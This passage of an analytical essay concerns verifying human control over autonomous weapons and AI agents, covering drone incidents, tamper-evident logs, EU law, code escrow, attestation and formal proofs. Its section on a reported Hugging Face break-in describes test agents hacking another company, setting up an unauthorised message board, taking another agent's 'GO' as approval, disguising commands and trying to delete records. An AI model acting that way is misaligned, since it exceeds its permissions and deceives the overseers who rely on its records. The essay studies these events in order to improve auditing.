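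Several publications took the passage to mean that robots may have hunted people on their own for the first time. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) noted that the panel didn't quite say this. A weapon that doesn't need a link to its operator may still have one, and the panel's sentence covers ordinary drones as well as autonomous ones. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints an analysis from The Verge in which two specialists disagree. Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" that the drones had used machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but that nobody necessarily knew whether it had been. He also noted that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting, which makes it harder to tell which weapon killed whom.

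The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone had attacked autonomously in Libya, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Kallenborn reports that Turkey's head of defence industries also denied it but acknowledged that Turkish platforms can field the technology.

Kallenborn's methods wouldn't have helped much here, because the panel's account of the fighting gives no reaction times, numbers of drones or operators, or flight logs. Wreckage alone would probably not have shown whether a human ordered the attack, because a Kargu-2 carries the equipment both to be flown by hand and to steer itself with machine vision. Jamming of the Kargu-2 could have been a reason to let it act alone, but the panel describes only jamming aimed at Haftar's drones.

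Sealed records could have shown whether a human ordered the attack only if the attackers had taken part in the scheme. The panel listed the delivery of the Kargu-2 as a Turkish violation of the arms embargo. In June 2020 Turkish frigates blocked three attempts to inspect a freighter bound for Libya. Turkey said the ship carried medical supplies, a claim the panel found "totally unconvincing". A government that hides its deliveries is unlikely to register the drones with an international body.

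Buyers might have more influence over open sales. The Future Society argues that African governments often can't verify the targeting software in weapons they buy, but could write enforceable conditions into their contracts and test them regionally. The contracts could require a sealed recorder, though that requirement would bind only the buyer's own forces.

### Zaporizhzhia, 2026

Investigators had far better evidence after a Russian attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer (2026) reported the case for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. According to Meduza's summary of the investigation, *NYT* (2026), the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The Molniya drones that Ukrainian experts examined had cameras but no antennas to communicate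 with an operator. Each contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars.

None of this proves that the drones chose their own targets. Their computers also held images of the terrain, so the drones could have been comparing the ground with those images to reach a fixed point. The decisive evidence was the code, which Russia had not encrypted. The Ukrainian experts said it showed which kinds of objects the drones had been trained to recognise and attack.

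The evidence comes from one side in the war. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two other Molniya drones, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia module in each, but the Times article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. That drone's code alone also can't show what happened in the last seconds. The drone never reached its chosen target. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

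How much the machine decided is also debatable. Humans sent the drone to the petrol station, and the software chose an aim point there, such as a propane tank. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS calls the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Russia could argue that a human selected the petrol station as the target and that the computer only chose where to hit it. Examining the code can't settle that disagreement, because it is about what counts as selecting a target.

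Future investigators may not even be able to read the code, since Russia could easily encrypt it. Their remaining evidence would be the camera, the computer and the absence of an antenna.

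## Do activity logs work better for commercial AI agents?

The sealed-record scheme for weapons would require armies to fit new recorders to their drones. A commercial agent already produces most of its record, because it needs a running history of requests and results to keep working on its task. Keeping a log can mean little more than saving this history. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that AI agents' actions are in some ways easier to follow than those of human agents, since developers can make the software record everything it does.

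### What a log holds and who keeps it

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a logging system whose entries have eight parts. For an invented refund of $620, an entry might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Intent | The model asks to refund $620 on an order |
| Policy check | A rule sends refunds above $500 to a clerk |
| Human approval | The clerk's identity, the prompt she saw and the time |
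| Execution | The exact command sent to the payment system |
| Effects | The payment system's reply |
| Context | Hashes of the customer's email and the order record |
| Code | The versions of the agent and its tools |
| Delegation | Which other agent, if any, asked for the refund |

An auditor can check a rule about human consent mostly from the records of the approval and the execution. They show whether the clerk agreed before the money moved, and whether she agreed to the same amount. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that the approval carry a cryptographic signature tied to the specific action, because anyone who can write to the log can type in a clerk's name.

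Activity logs leave out the model's reasoning, which varies between models, may contain trade secrets and is sometimes off limits under the provider's contract. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers record this reasoning, including how an agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved affected its decisions.

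*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* makes a different criticism, arguing that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls miss many serious failures. These failures arise when people are unclear about their roles or don't really exercise oversight. A log could show that a clerk approved forty refunds in a minute, but not whether her manager had told her to approve everything.

The idea of requiring such records is older than today's agents. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, called for standards on audit trails in safety-critical uses of AI. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal for agents in *Visibility into AI Agents*. They considered three measures: identifiers that show when an agent is involved in a transaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. They wanted more detailed logs for riskier work and called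 for more research before anyone put the measures into practice.

Chan and colleagues also describe who can hold which records. The company that serves the model can see everything that goes in and out of it. A bank or an airline sees only the requests that reach its own systems, but it has a better view of what those requests did. Either may choose to keep no records. At the time of writing, some cloud providers already offered business customers language models without logging, although Google's version kept records for 72 hours.

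### How a hash tree protects a log

A company that keeps its own log can rewrite it after an accident. Web engineers had a similar problem with certificates, the digital documents a browser uses to check that it has reached, for example, a bank's real site. If an issuer gave an impostor a certificate, the bank might never hear of it. Issuers therefore enter certificates in public append-only logs, where they can add new entries but no one can change old ones unnoticed.

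These logs are hash trees. The operator hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until only one hash is left, called the root. For a log with four entries, where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two hashes end to end:

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂)
h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)
root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator gives the auditor the entry, h₄ and h₁₂. The auditor hashes the entry to get h₃, computes h₃₄ and then the root, and compares the result with the root the operator published earlier. If anyone had changed entry 3, the roots would differ.

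Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The auditor doesn't have to see any other entry, so a shop could show a regulator one refund without exposing other customers' records. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries. According to *Right to History* (2026), which applies the method to agents, such logs now protect billions of certificates.

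All of this requires someone outside the company to hold a copy of the root. Otherwise the company could change an entry, rebuild the tree and present the new root as the original. It could also show two auditors different logs, each internally consistent. Bindschaedler and colleagues write the root of each batch of entries to a public blockchain. They note that a trusted timestamping service would be simpler for parties who can agree on one in advance.

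They tested the system by editing, deleting and swapping entries at ten places in a log of 10,000, and it detected every change without a false alarm. The mathematics nearly guarantees that result, so the overhead figures are more informative. Recording a typical action took 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes. Publishing the roots cost about $2.30 per 100,000 actions at the fees they assumed. At those rates, a million actions would need about half a gigabyte of storage and $23 in fees. Most of the actions were synthetic, and the 38 real ones came from five coding runs. Still, the overhead could be many times higher without deterring a company.

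With batching, an intruder can still rewrite the newest log entries until the system publishes the next root. If an agent acts once a second and the system publishes a root every 100 actions, up to the last 100 seconds of entries are exposed.

### Actions that never reach the log

A hash tree proves that an entry is present and unchanged, but not that the company entered every action, because a tree with one action missing is as valid as a complete one. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their recorder does not guarantee completeness. If an agent acts by a route that bypasses the recorder, nothing in the log will show it. The recorder also can't guarantee that an entry was true when written, particularly after an intruder has taken over the machine.

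Lists of drone attacks have the same problem, since an army can leave its violations off. Web certificates largely avoid it because major browsers reject a certificate that comes without evidence of logging, so an issuer gains nothing by leaving one out of the log.

Something similar could work for agents that deal with other companies. A payment firm could refuse any refund from an agent without proof that a log contained both the request and the clerk's signed approval. Chan and colleagues suggested a milder version, in which banks turn away agents that lack an identifier from a trusted provider. They conceded that an agent might pass for a human customer, and that the rule would give the trusted providers considerable power over everyone else.

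Even without such a rule, auditors can compare a company's log with outside records. Suppose a shop's agent issues 10,000 refunds, 100 of them without a clerk, and the shop leaves those 100 out of its log. The bank's records still show 10,000 refunds, so the auditor knows that 100 are missing. Banks keep these records routinely, whereas someone investigating drone strikes has to assemble a comparable list from videos and hospital records.

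The shop might reply that its staff issued the 100 refunds by hand. To rule this out, the bank would have to give agents and employees separate credentials. The comparison also doesn't work for actions that stay inside the company, such as deleting a customer's file. But for payments, it largely solves the problem that makes sealed military records easy to evade.

### What European law requires

The EU AI Act will make logging compulsory for some agents. Systems that the Act classes as high-risk must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Businesses that use the systems must keep logs for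 the same minimum period and assign oversight to competent, trained people with sufficient authority (European Commission, *Article 26*).

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system's design should also help the people overseeing it stay aware that they may rely on it too much. Since the EU AI Act generally doesn't require them to approve each action, the log doesn't need to record approvals. The exception is remote biometric identification, where logs must identify the people who verified a match. The Act doesn't require hash trees or any other cryptographic protection against tampering.

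Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its purpose. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk areas. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally have to keep logs, while one that writes code or buys office supplies would not, however autonomous it is. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat human involvement as irrelevant to the classification. An employer therefore can't avoid the duties by having a manager approve each ranking. In the Geneva talks, by contrast, a human step between identifying a target and attacking it can take a weapon out of the definition.

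These duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed areas, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices that already have their own safety rules. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly. Providers update agents often, so agents may not stay exempt for long, but a company could argue for some time about which updates are significant.

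### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents offline and isolated from each other. It later let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research study the incident. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), shows that investigators can learn a lot from agent records but may learn it late.

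The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They could often trace which agent had given work to which. They also concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored, and were less interested in stealing the answers.

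The conclusion about motive relied heavily on the recorded reasoning. A log of actions alone would have shown the break-in but much less about why it happened. This is a good reason to record reasoning, at least in high-risk tests.

An activity log has to identify who gave each approval. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent doubted that it was allowed to run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent wrote "GO" on a message board, and the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. A log entry reading only "approved" would not have shown that the approval came from another agent rather than a human.

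METR also estimated how complete its records were by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the action behind each one in the transcripts. The agents in its collection had written well over 95 percent of the messages, but many transcripts had gaps, so METR put its coverage at a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board. METR could make this check because the board and the transcripts were two records of the same events, like the shop's log and the bank's.

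Some of these agents falsified their own records, which a drone would not do. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent had disguised at least one of the commands it ran. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. Agents also tried to delete messages. METR saw no attempt succeed but couldn't rule out that one had, partly because agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board before OpenAI copied the board. Publishing hash-tree roots would have exposed later deletions, but not entries that were false from the start. Preventing false entries requires a recorder that runs where the agent can't reach it.

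The reconstruction came well after the harm. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 and 12 July. OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July, OpenAI connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and the two reports appeared on 26 August. This failed Nitze's standard, which requires detection in time to respond. An OpenAI team had seen some of the evidence in late May, when an agent was using a message board, but the leaders who handled the first security incident in early July didn't grasp what it meant.

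Automated monitors that read a model's reasoning as it works could have shortened the delay. OpenAI used them for most of its internal coding agents but not for these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made the estimate. It now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests tool-using models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. Outside testers later reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

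The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their evidence. OpenAI set the period they could study, supplied the transcripts and could remove non-public information from their report. It first gave them about 285 transcripts, then a much fuller set after they pointed out what was missing. METR says it saw no sign of redacted transcripts and that OpenAI was forthcoming. For future incidents, METR wants investigators to have complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models themselves, according to The Decoder.

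### Who reads the logs?

A log costs little to store but may take a long time to read. Many of the METR transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If each had only one million, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript. Reading all 1,300 would take about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, whereas the investigators spent six days at OpenAI.

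They therefore left most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's deceptive conduct without making clear that it was deceptive. The reviewing model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but wasn't confident that it would have caught any.

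The difficulty is much smaller for narrow questions. To find out whether anyone paid more than $500 without a signed approval, an auditor can search the approval field without needing an AI to interpret the log. In one test by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a text search for safety checks in an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant entry. The researchers wrote the incidents and the questions themselves, so real investigations will be messier. An auditor can also check a random sample of entries, as inspectors might do with recorded attacks. Human approval is one of the easier things to audit, provided the rule names specific actions and the log has a field for them.

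### The cost to privacy

An agent that reads its owner's mail, books her doctor's appointments and pays her bills leaves a log that reveals much of her private life. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or companies could use such logs for surveillance, and that watching agents may be easier than watching people because a few providers hold the records.

A dispute over chatbots shows how this can happen. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had chosen to erase. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted the chats as possible evidence. Most of the people affected had nothing to do with the case. The order did not affect business customers whose contracts provided for no data retention, since OpenAI had nothing of theirs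 to preserve. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended that September.

The order covered conversations, but an agent's records would often reveal more because they also contain what it found in its owner's files and accounts. Companies that sell agents may respond by keeping fewer records. For example, Meta's planned encrypted version of Muse would protect people from an order like this one.

Bindschaedler and colleagues offer a compromise. Their system encrypts each entry with its own key and puts only hashes in the tree. If an auditor wants to see three entries out of a thousand, the company hands over three keys. This works as long as the company cooperates and the auditor accepts seeing only those three entries. A court that obtained the key to a whole batch could read everything in it. If the company destroys the keys to protect its users, the hashes still prove that a record existed,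 but nobody can find out what it contained.

### Servers, scaffolds and private machines

When the whole agent runs on a provider's servers, logs are easy to keep and routine. The provider holds the requests, the results and the approval gate's settings in one place, and banks and shops hold separate records of what the agent did. An auditor with access to both sets of records can check consent far more reliably than an arms inspector with sealed videos. The main risks are that the provider changes its own records, which published roots would expose, or that it keeps none.

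When a business runs its own scaffold and only rents the model from a provider, the log is split between the two companies. An auditor could compare the number of requests in the provider's log with the number of approvals in the business's, and a shortfall would need explaining. But the business may have a contract under which the provider keeps no logs, or it may use models from several providers. If agents from several companies work together, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes whoever coordinates them responsible for keeping their records consistent. This is sensible, although the coordinator may also be the company with the most reason to conceal information.

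An agent on private hardware keeps a log only if its owner wants one. Some owners will, because a record could help them in a dispute with a bank or a customer. Chan and colleagues suggest encouraging this by having courts take good records into account when they decide who is liable for an agent's mistakes. They also suggest that cloud companies ask their largest customers for proof of logging, but this wouldn't cover an agent on someone's own computer. An owner who wants to hide what an agent did can turn off logging, leaving investigators with whatever records the agent's bank, mail provider or victims kept.

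## Can inspectors examine the code or hold a sealed copy of it?

Logs and recordings are reliable only if the owner keeps them honestly. Inspectors would depend less on the owner if they could examine the software itself, but militaries consider their code too secret to show and can change it after the inspectors leave. To get around this, inspectors could read only the small part of the system that releases the weapon, or they could take a sealed copy of the software and check later that the machine still runs the same version.

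### Open and closed zones in a drone

Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, argues that inspectors looking for AI in a drone would not have to read all of its code, because the drone consists of subsystems for navigation, fuel, communications, firing and so on. He would divide these into two groups. "Quarantine zones" stay closed, and inspectors assume that AI controls them. These zones would usually include the operating system, which militaries are unlikely to show. "Verification zones" are open, so inspectors can read their code and examine their hardware. Designers would know in advance which parts were open and would keep secret technology out of them.

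The closed parts must not be able to fire the weapon. The simplest solution is to have no wire between them and the weapon. If they need to communicate with it, every message goes through a "verification checkpoint", a short program that decides which instructions to accept and from whom.

Mittelsteadt's example is a drone that may not use force without a human in the loop. The fuel system stays closed to the inspector because it is irrelevant to that rule. The weapon-release system is open, so she reads its code to check for AI, then traces where its commands come from. If a command to fire can come from a closed zone, an AI might have sent it, and she can't certify the drone. If commands can come only from an open zone that has no AI and takes its orders from a human, the drone passes. A looser version, the "centaur checkpoint", accepts target coordinates from a navigation AI in a closed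 zone, but not orders to fire.

Mittelsteadt leaves the design of checkpoints to engineers. A simple one might work like this:

```
on request to release the weapon at a target:
    order = latest order received by radio
    if the operator's key did not sign order: refuse
    if order names a different target: refuse
    if order is more than 10 seconds old: refuse
    if an earlier release used order: refuse
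    mark order as used
    release the weapon
```

Only someone with the operator's secret key can produce the signature, so if the key stays on the ground, software elsewhere on the drone can't forge an order. Inspectors could then tell a drone that waits for orders from one that doesn't, because the two would differ in the part that inspectors may read.

The checkpoint still has gaps. A signature shows which key signed the order, but a program at the ground station could have used that key, so the open zone has to include the operator's console. The comparison of targets also relies on the drone's recognition software, which is in a closed zone, to report what the drone is aiming at. If that software mistakes a bus for the truck the operator chose, the order passes all four checks.

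The scheme also assumes that a drone has a separate part for releasing weapons. A one-way attack drone flies into its target, so the navigation software carries out the attack. A checkpoint on the fuse could keep the warhead unarmed until a signed order arrives. But an army that expects jamming will want to arm the fuse early, and from then on the closed navigation software determines what the drone hits. The scheme is therefore much better suited to large drones that fire missiles and return to base than to the small ones that Ukraine and Russia use in large numbers.

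Mittelsteadt also acknowledges that the subsystems of existing weapons are so closely connected that separating them may be impossible, that a checkpoint could slow a weapon down, and that open code may help hackers. He expects states to introduce the zones gradually in new designs, and notes that the United States was still working on the changes required by the Chemical Weapons Convention more than twenty years after joining.

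War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that limiting what inspectors see leaves some doubt. Here the doubt would be about hidden connections, because an inspector who can't open the closed zones has to confirm from the outside that none of them has a second route to the trigger.

### Looking for AI chips

If a state refuses to show any code, Mittelsteadt suggests that inspectors look for AI chips, which perform many simple calculations in parallel, as neural networks require. If the weapon-release system has no such chip and no connection to a subsystem that might have one, AI probably doesn't control it. He recommends this only as a first check, because ordinary processors can also run AI, though usually more slowly, and may be enough for small drones.

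Mittelsteadt's optimism about the method rested partly on a forecast he cited in 2021. The consulting firm McKinsey had estimated in January 2019 that 70 percent of the chips in AI systems would be specialised AI chips within five years. Those five years have passed, and the drones in Ukraine only partly fit the prediction. The Nvidia Jetson Orin in the Russian Molniya drones has a graphics processor, which Mittelsteadt counts as an AI chip, so an inspector would find it. But other Russian designs reportedly select targets with a Raspberry Pi 4, whose main processor is general-purpose. Mittelsteadt thought regulators might not worry much about a weapon too slow to be a real threat, but a cheap processor seems to be fast enough for some attacks.

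Inspectors couldn't learn much about whether a drone can select its own targets by searching for a chip, either. Terminal guidance may need the same chip as target selection, and a weapon may not need one to find targets, since the Harpy was finding radars long before such chips were common. Inspectors can therefore use a chip search to confirm that a weapon-release system has no processor capable of making decisions, but they would learn little about the drone as a whole.

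### Detecting later changes

The owner can still load new software after inspectors leave. To detect this, Mittelsteadt proposes that they record a hash of the approved code, which would not reveal the code itself, and compute the hash again at the next visit. A device on the drone could also compute the hash from time to time and broadcast it.

He also considers obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still works but people can't understand it. Inspectors could keep the scrambled copy and compare it line by line with the code they find later. But he cites an estimate from DARPA, the US military's research agency, that the best methods of the time took only about a day to crack. Because a scrambled copy still runs, a rival could also experiment with it to learn what the weapon can do.

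His most unusual proposal uses Van Eck radiation, the faint radio waves that computers emit while they work. A sensor on the drone would learn the patterns that the approved software produces and report any unfamiliar one, without needing to read the code. In DARPA-funded research, a similar method detected malware more than 99 percent of the time. Unlike a hash, the sensor might also detect a function that was in the approved software but never ran during the inspection.

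A drone in combat is much harder to monitor this way than a computer in a laboratory. Mittelsteadt lists ageing circuits, power lines and radar jammers among the things that could change the readings, and neural networks may produce different emissions for different images. Even if only one report in a thousand was a false alarm, 1,000 drones reporting once a day would give inspectors about one false alarm to investigate every day. The sensor is also still theoretical, and it would give a warning only when the autonomous function first runs, which may be during an attack.

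### Depositing a sealed copy

Code escrow began as a business practice. A company that depends on a supplier's program pays a third party to hold the source code, and receives the code if the supplier goes bankrupt. Under an arms treaty, a state could deposit its weapon's software with an international body before deploying the weapon. Nobody would read the copy unless an agreed event occurred, such as a disputed attack.

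A sealed copy of the code helps even if a state says after an attack that it has lost its code, because investigators already have a copy. A hash can prove that the code is unchanged, but only if the state produces the code.

There seems to be no detailed published proposal for holding autonomous weapons' code in escrow. The nearest ideas are informal. Altmann suggests that, before there is a treaty, a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes of attack recordings and confirm on request that a recording is genuine. Mittelsteadt's inspectors would keep hashes or scrambled code. Neither the intermediary nor the inspectors would store software that investigators could open and read.

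One likely reason is that the deposit would be an obvious target for spies. The state could encrypt its copy and split the key among five countries, so that any three together could open it. Cryptographers have known how to do this since 1979. But the state would have to trust that no three would open the copy in secret, and after an attack, investigators could open it only if three governments agreed.

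A deposited copy also proves nothing about the drone until someone matches it to the software on board. A state could deposit a program that always waits for orders and fly its drones with a different one. Investigators must first establish what machine code, the instructions a processor executes, the deposited source code produces. Compilers, the programs that do this translation, often add details such as dates, so the same source code can produce different machine code unless developers prevent it. A faulty compiler can also introduce errors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this risk as a reason to examine the machine code directly. A useful deposit would include the source code, the machine code and the compiler.

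### Matching the copy to the machine

Investigators then have to show that the drone runs this machine code. They can't just ask it for a hash, because a dishonest program could store the right answer and repeat it. Attestation gives the job to a security chip. When the computer starts, a piece of code that the owner can't change hashes the next program before running it and sends the hash to the chip. That program does the same for the one after it. The chip combines the hashes into a single value R:

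R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(next program))

Software can add to this chain but can't set R to a value of its choice. The inspector sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with R, using a key that is supposed to stay inside the chip. The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old answer. The inspector then uses the deposited copy to work out what R should be and compares that with the signed value.

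Hardware attestation is already in civilian use. Since 2024, Apple's devices have sent some AI requests to the company's servers only if the receiving server attests that it is running software Apple has published for inspection. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists hardware attestation as one of four ways to check AI developers, along with audits, software records and protection for whistleblowers.

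Attestation is weaker when the suspect owns the machine, because the suspect can take the chip apart. In October 2025, researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys, in some cases including attestation keys, from current server processors. An army with an attestation key could sign any answer it liked. Rival states would also have to agree on who makes the chip, since the manufacturer might keep a copy of the key.

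Even a chip that works correctly reports only on its own computer. If the army wires a second computer to the weapon, the attestation will still be correct but won't reveal the second computer. The attestation also covers only what the computer loaded at startup, so it may miss code that gets in later through a security flaw. Inspectors would still need to open the casing, trace the wires and reseal it.

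### Slot machines and voting machines

Gambling regulators routinely do much of this. In Nevada, manufacturers submit their slot machine software to the state's Gaming Control Board, which tests it and keeps the approved version on file. The board's inspectors can visit a casino unannounced, compare a machine's software with the approved version, and shut the machine down if the two differ. A casino that refuses an inspection could lose its licence, but arms inspectors have no equivalent power over a country.

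The visits are spot checks, which also suit the broader verification problem. Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues (2020) note in *Modernizing Arms Control* that states can't inventory intangible technology as they can missiles, so they have had to verify it through risk assessment and statistically meaningful spot checks.

The system also depends on honest inspectors. Ronald Harris, who examined gambling software for the Nevada board, used his access in the early 1990s to rig slot machines to pay out when a player inserted coins in a certain sequence. He was caught only after an accomplice's suspicious win in New Jersey in 1995. A treaty body's inspectors would have similar access to weapons, and they would come from countries with more at stake than gambling winnings.

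American voting machines go through a similar procedure, although federal certification is voluntary unless a state requires it. A laboratory tests the system and compiles its source code under controlled conditions to make a "trusted build". Election officials can then compare hashes of their installed software with those of the trusted build. Some states also require manufacturers to place their source code in escrow. In 2005 the manufacturer Diebold withdrew from North Carolina over a law that required it to deposit all of its machines' source code. Diebold said it had no right to hand over other companies' code, such as Microsoft's Windows. A business that builds an agent on a rented model would have the same problem.

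Elections don't have to rely on the software checks, because officials can count a random sample of paper ballots by hand and compare the result with the machines' count. With a large enough sample, this works even if nobody knows what the software does.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Software can match the approved version exactly and still break the rules. Volkswagen's diesel engines had a program that recognised official emissions tests from clues such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. It ran the emission controls fully during a test and reduced them on the road. Comparing the software in a customer's car with the version that passed the test would probably have shown no difference, because both contained this program.

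Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem in 2013 by fitting cars with measuring instruments and driving them on ordinary roads. A Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen offered technical excuses before admitting the deception in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

Reading the code would have helped if someone had known what to look for. In 2017 another group of researchers examined about 900 versions of engine software and found that more than 400 probably contained a function for recognizing tests. But they had the road measurements to guide them, which an inspector at an arms factory wouldn't have.

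A drone could recognise a test range from its coordinates, or from the absence of jamming, and wait for orders only there. The equivalent of the road test would be to watch it in combat, which would again mean relying on sealed recordings and wreckage. Commercial agents are much easier to test this way, because a regulator can open an ordinary account without revealing who it is.

### What a proof can establish about a gate

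Tests cover only the situations that someone tried, so inspectors might prefer a mathematical proof that a program never fires without an order. No general method can determine whether this is true of any given program. Suppose a program called CHECK could read any other program and always determine correctly whether it would ever fire without an order. Someone could then write a drone program that runs CHECK on its own code, fires without an order if the result is "never", and doesn't fire if the result is "sometimes". Either result would be wrong, so CHECK can't exist. Alan Turing published an argument of this type in 1936, and Henry Rice later extended the limit to every nontrivial question about what programs compute.

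The limit applies to a method that must work for every program. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) points out that a universal proof machine is impossible but that people have proved significant programs correct, including a realistic compiler called CompCert. A treaty could therefore require states to supply a proof with each gate, and inspectors could reject any gate without one, even if it happened to be harmless. The proof might have to establish the following:

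For every possible sequence of inputs, each release of the weapon follows a signed order for the same target that is no more than ten seconds old and has not been used for an earlier release.

This would rule out hiding a trick like Volkswagen's in the gate. If the gate behaved differently away from the test range, the statement would be false and could have no valid proof.

Such proofs used to take a great deal of expert work. Proving the core of the seL4 operating system correct took years, though it has only about 8,700 lines of code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test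 Entry Points* (2026).

The proofs are far too long for people to read. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines in total, with roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. At about 33 lines per instruction, a gate with 1,000 instructions might need around 33,000 lines. Nobody has to read the proofs or trust the AI that wrote them, because a small program called a proof checker rejects invalid ones (Kleppmann, *Prediction*, 2025). Two hostile states could each run their own checker on the same proof.

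Claude proved that each of 239 test programs will exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, for any input under 64 megabytes. The proof assumes a single-threaded program and a particular model of the processor and operating system, and it does not rule out every kind of bug. A drone program could attack a bus without an order and still meet this standard, because nothing crashes. Such a fault is a logic bug, where software breaks the rules it is supposed to follow. According to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

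A proof about the messaging app Signal comes closer to what a weapons gate would need. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove several properties of Signal's unmodified code, including authentication, which means that a message really comes from its supposed sender. A weapons gate would have to check the same thing about an order to fire. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, but people still have to trust the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor on which the proof rests. States would have to agree on the equivalent for a weapon.

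Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, explain how a valid proof can still be misleading. They work for a company that sells verification, but their examples are convincing. In one, an AI system had to formalise the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The system made x a natural number, and since no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, the condition could never hold and the claim became provable. A treaty could have the same problem. If the specification defines an "order" as any message with a valid signature, a program at the ground station could sign the message, and the proof would still be correct.

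Errors can also arise in the code around the proven part. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports that over a decade, bugs repeatedly appeared in unverified wrappers and interfaces, while large verified components remained free of them. Symbolic Software (2026) criticises the company behind libcrux, a formally verified cryptographic library, for playing down an internal-layer bug that made the library produce wrong results. The bug affected users even though it was outside the proven part, and a bug in a missile's unproven code could likewise cause it to hit someone.

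Inspectors who have the code still can't read a neural network. A recognition network consists of millions or billions of numbers set by training, and no line in it defines what counts as a tank. To prove that it recognises tanks correctly, someone would have to define a tank in terms of pixels. Deliberate deception is even harder to find. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions in cryptography, that whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor that no practical test of its outputs will reveal. For some simple kinds of model, examining the weights won't reveal the backdoor either.

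A proof about the gate avoids this problem because it treats the network as untrusted. The proof covers every possible sequence of inputs, including anything the network might send by mistake or because of a backdoor. Inspectors therefore don't need to understand the network to know that a release needs a signed order, but they can't know whether the missile will hit what the operator saw.

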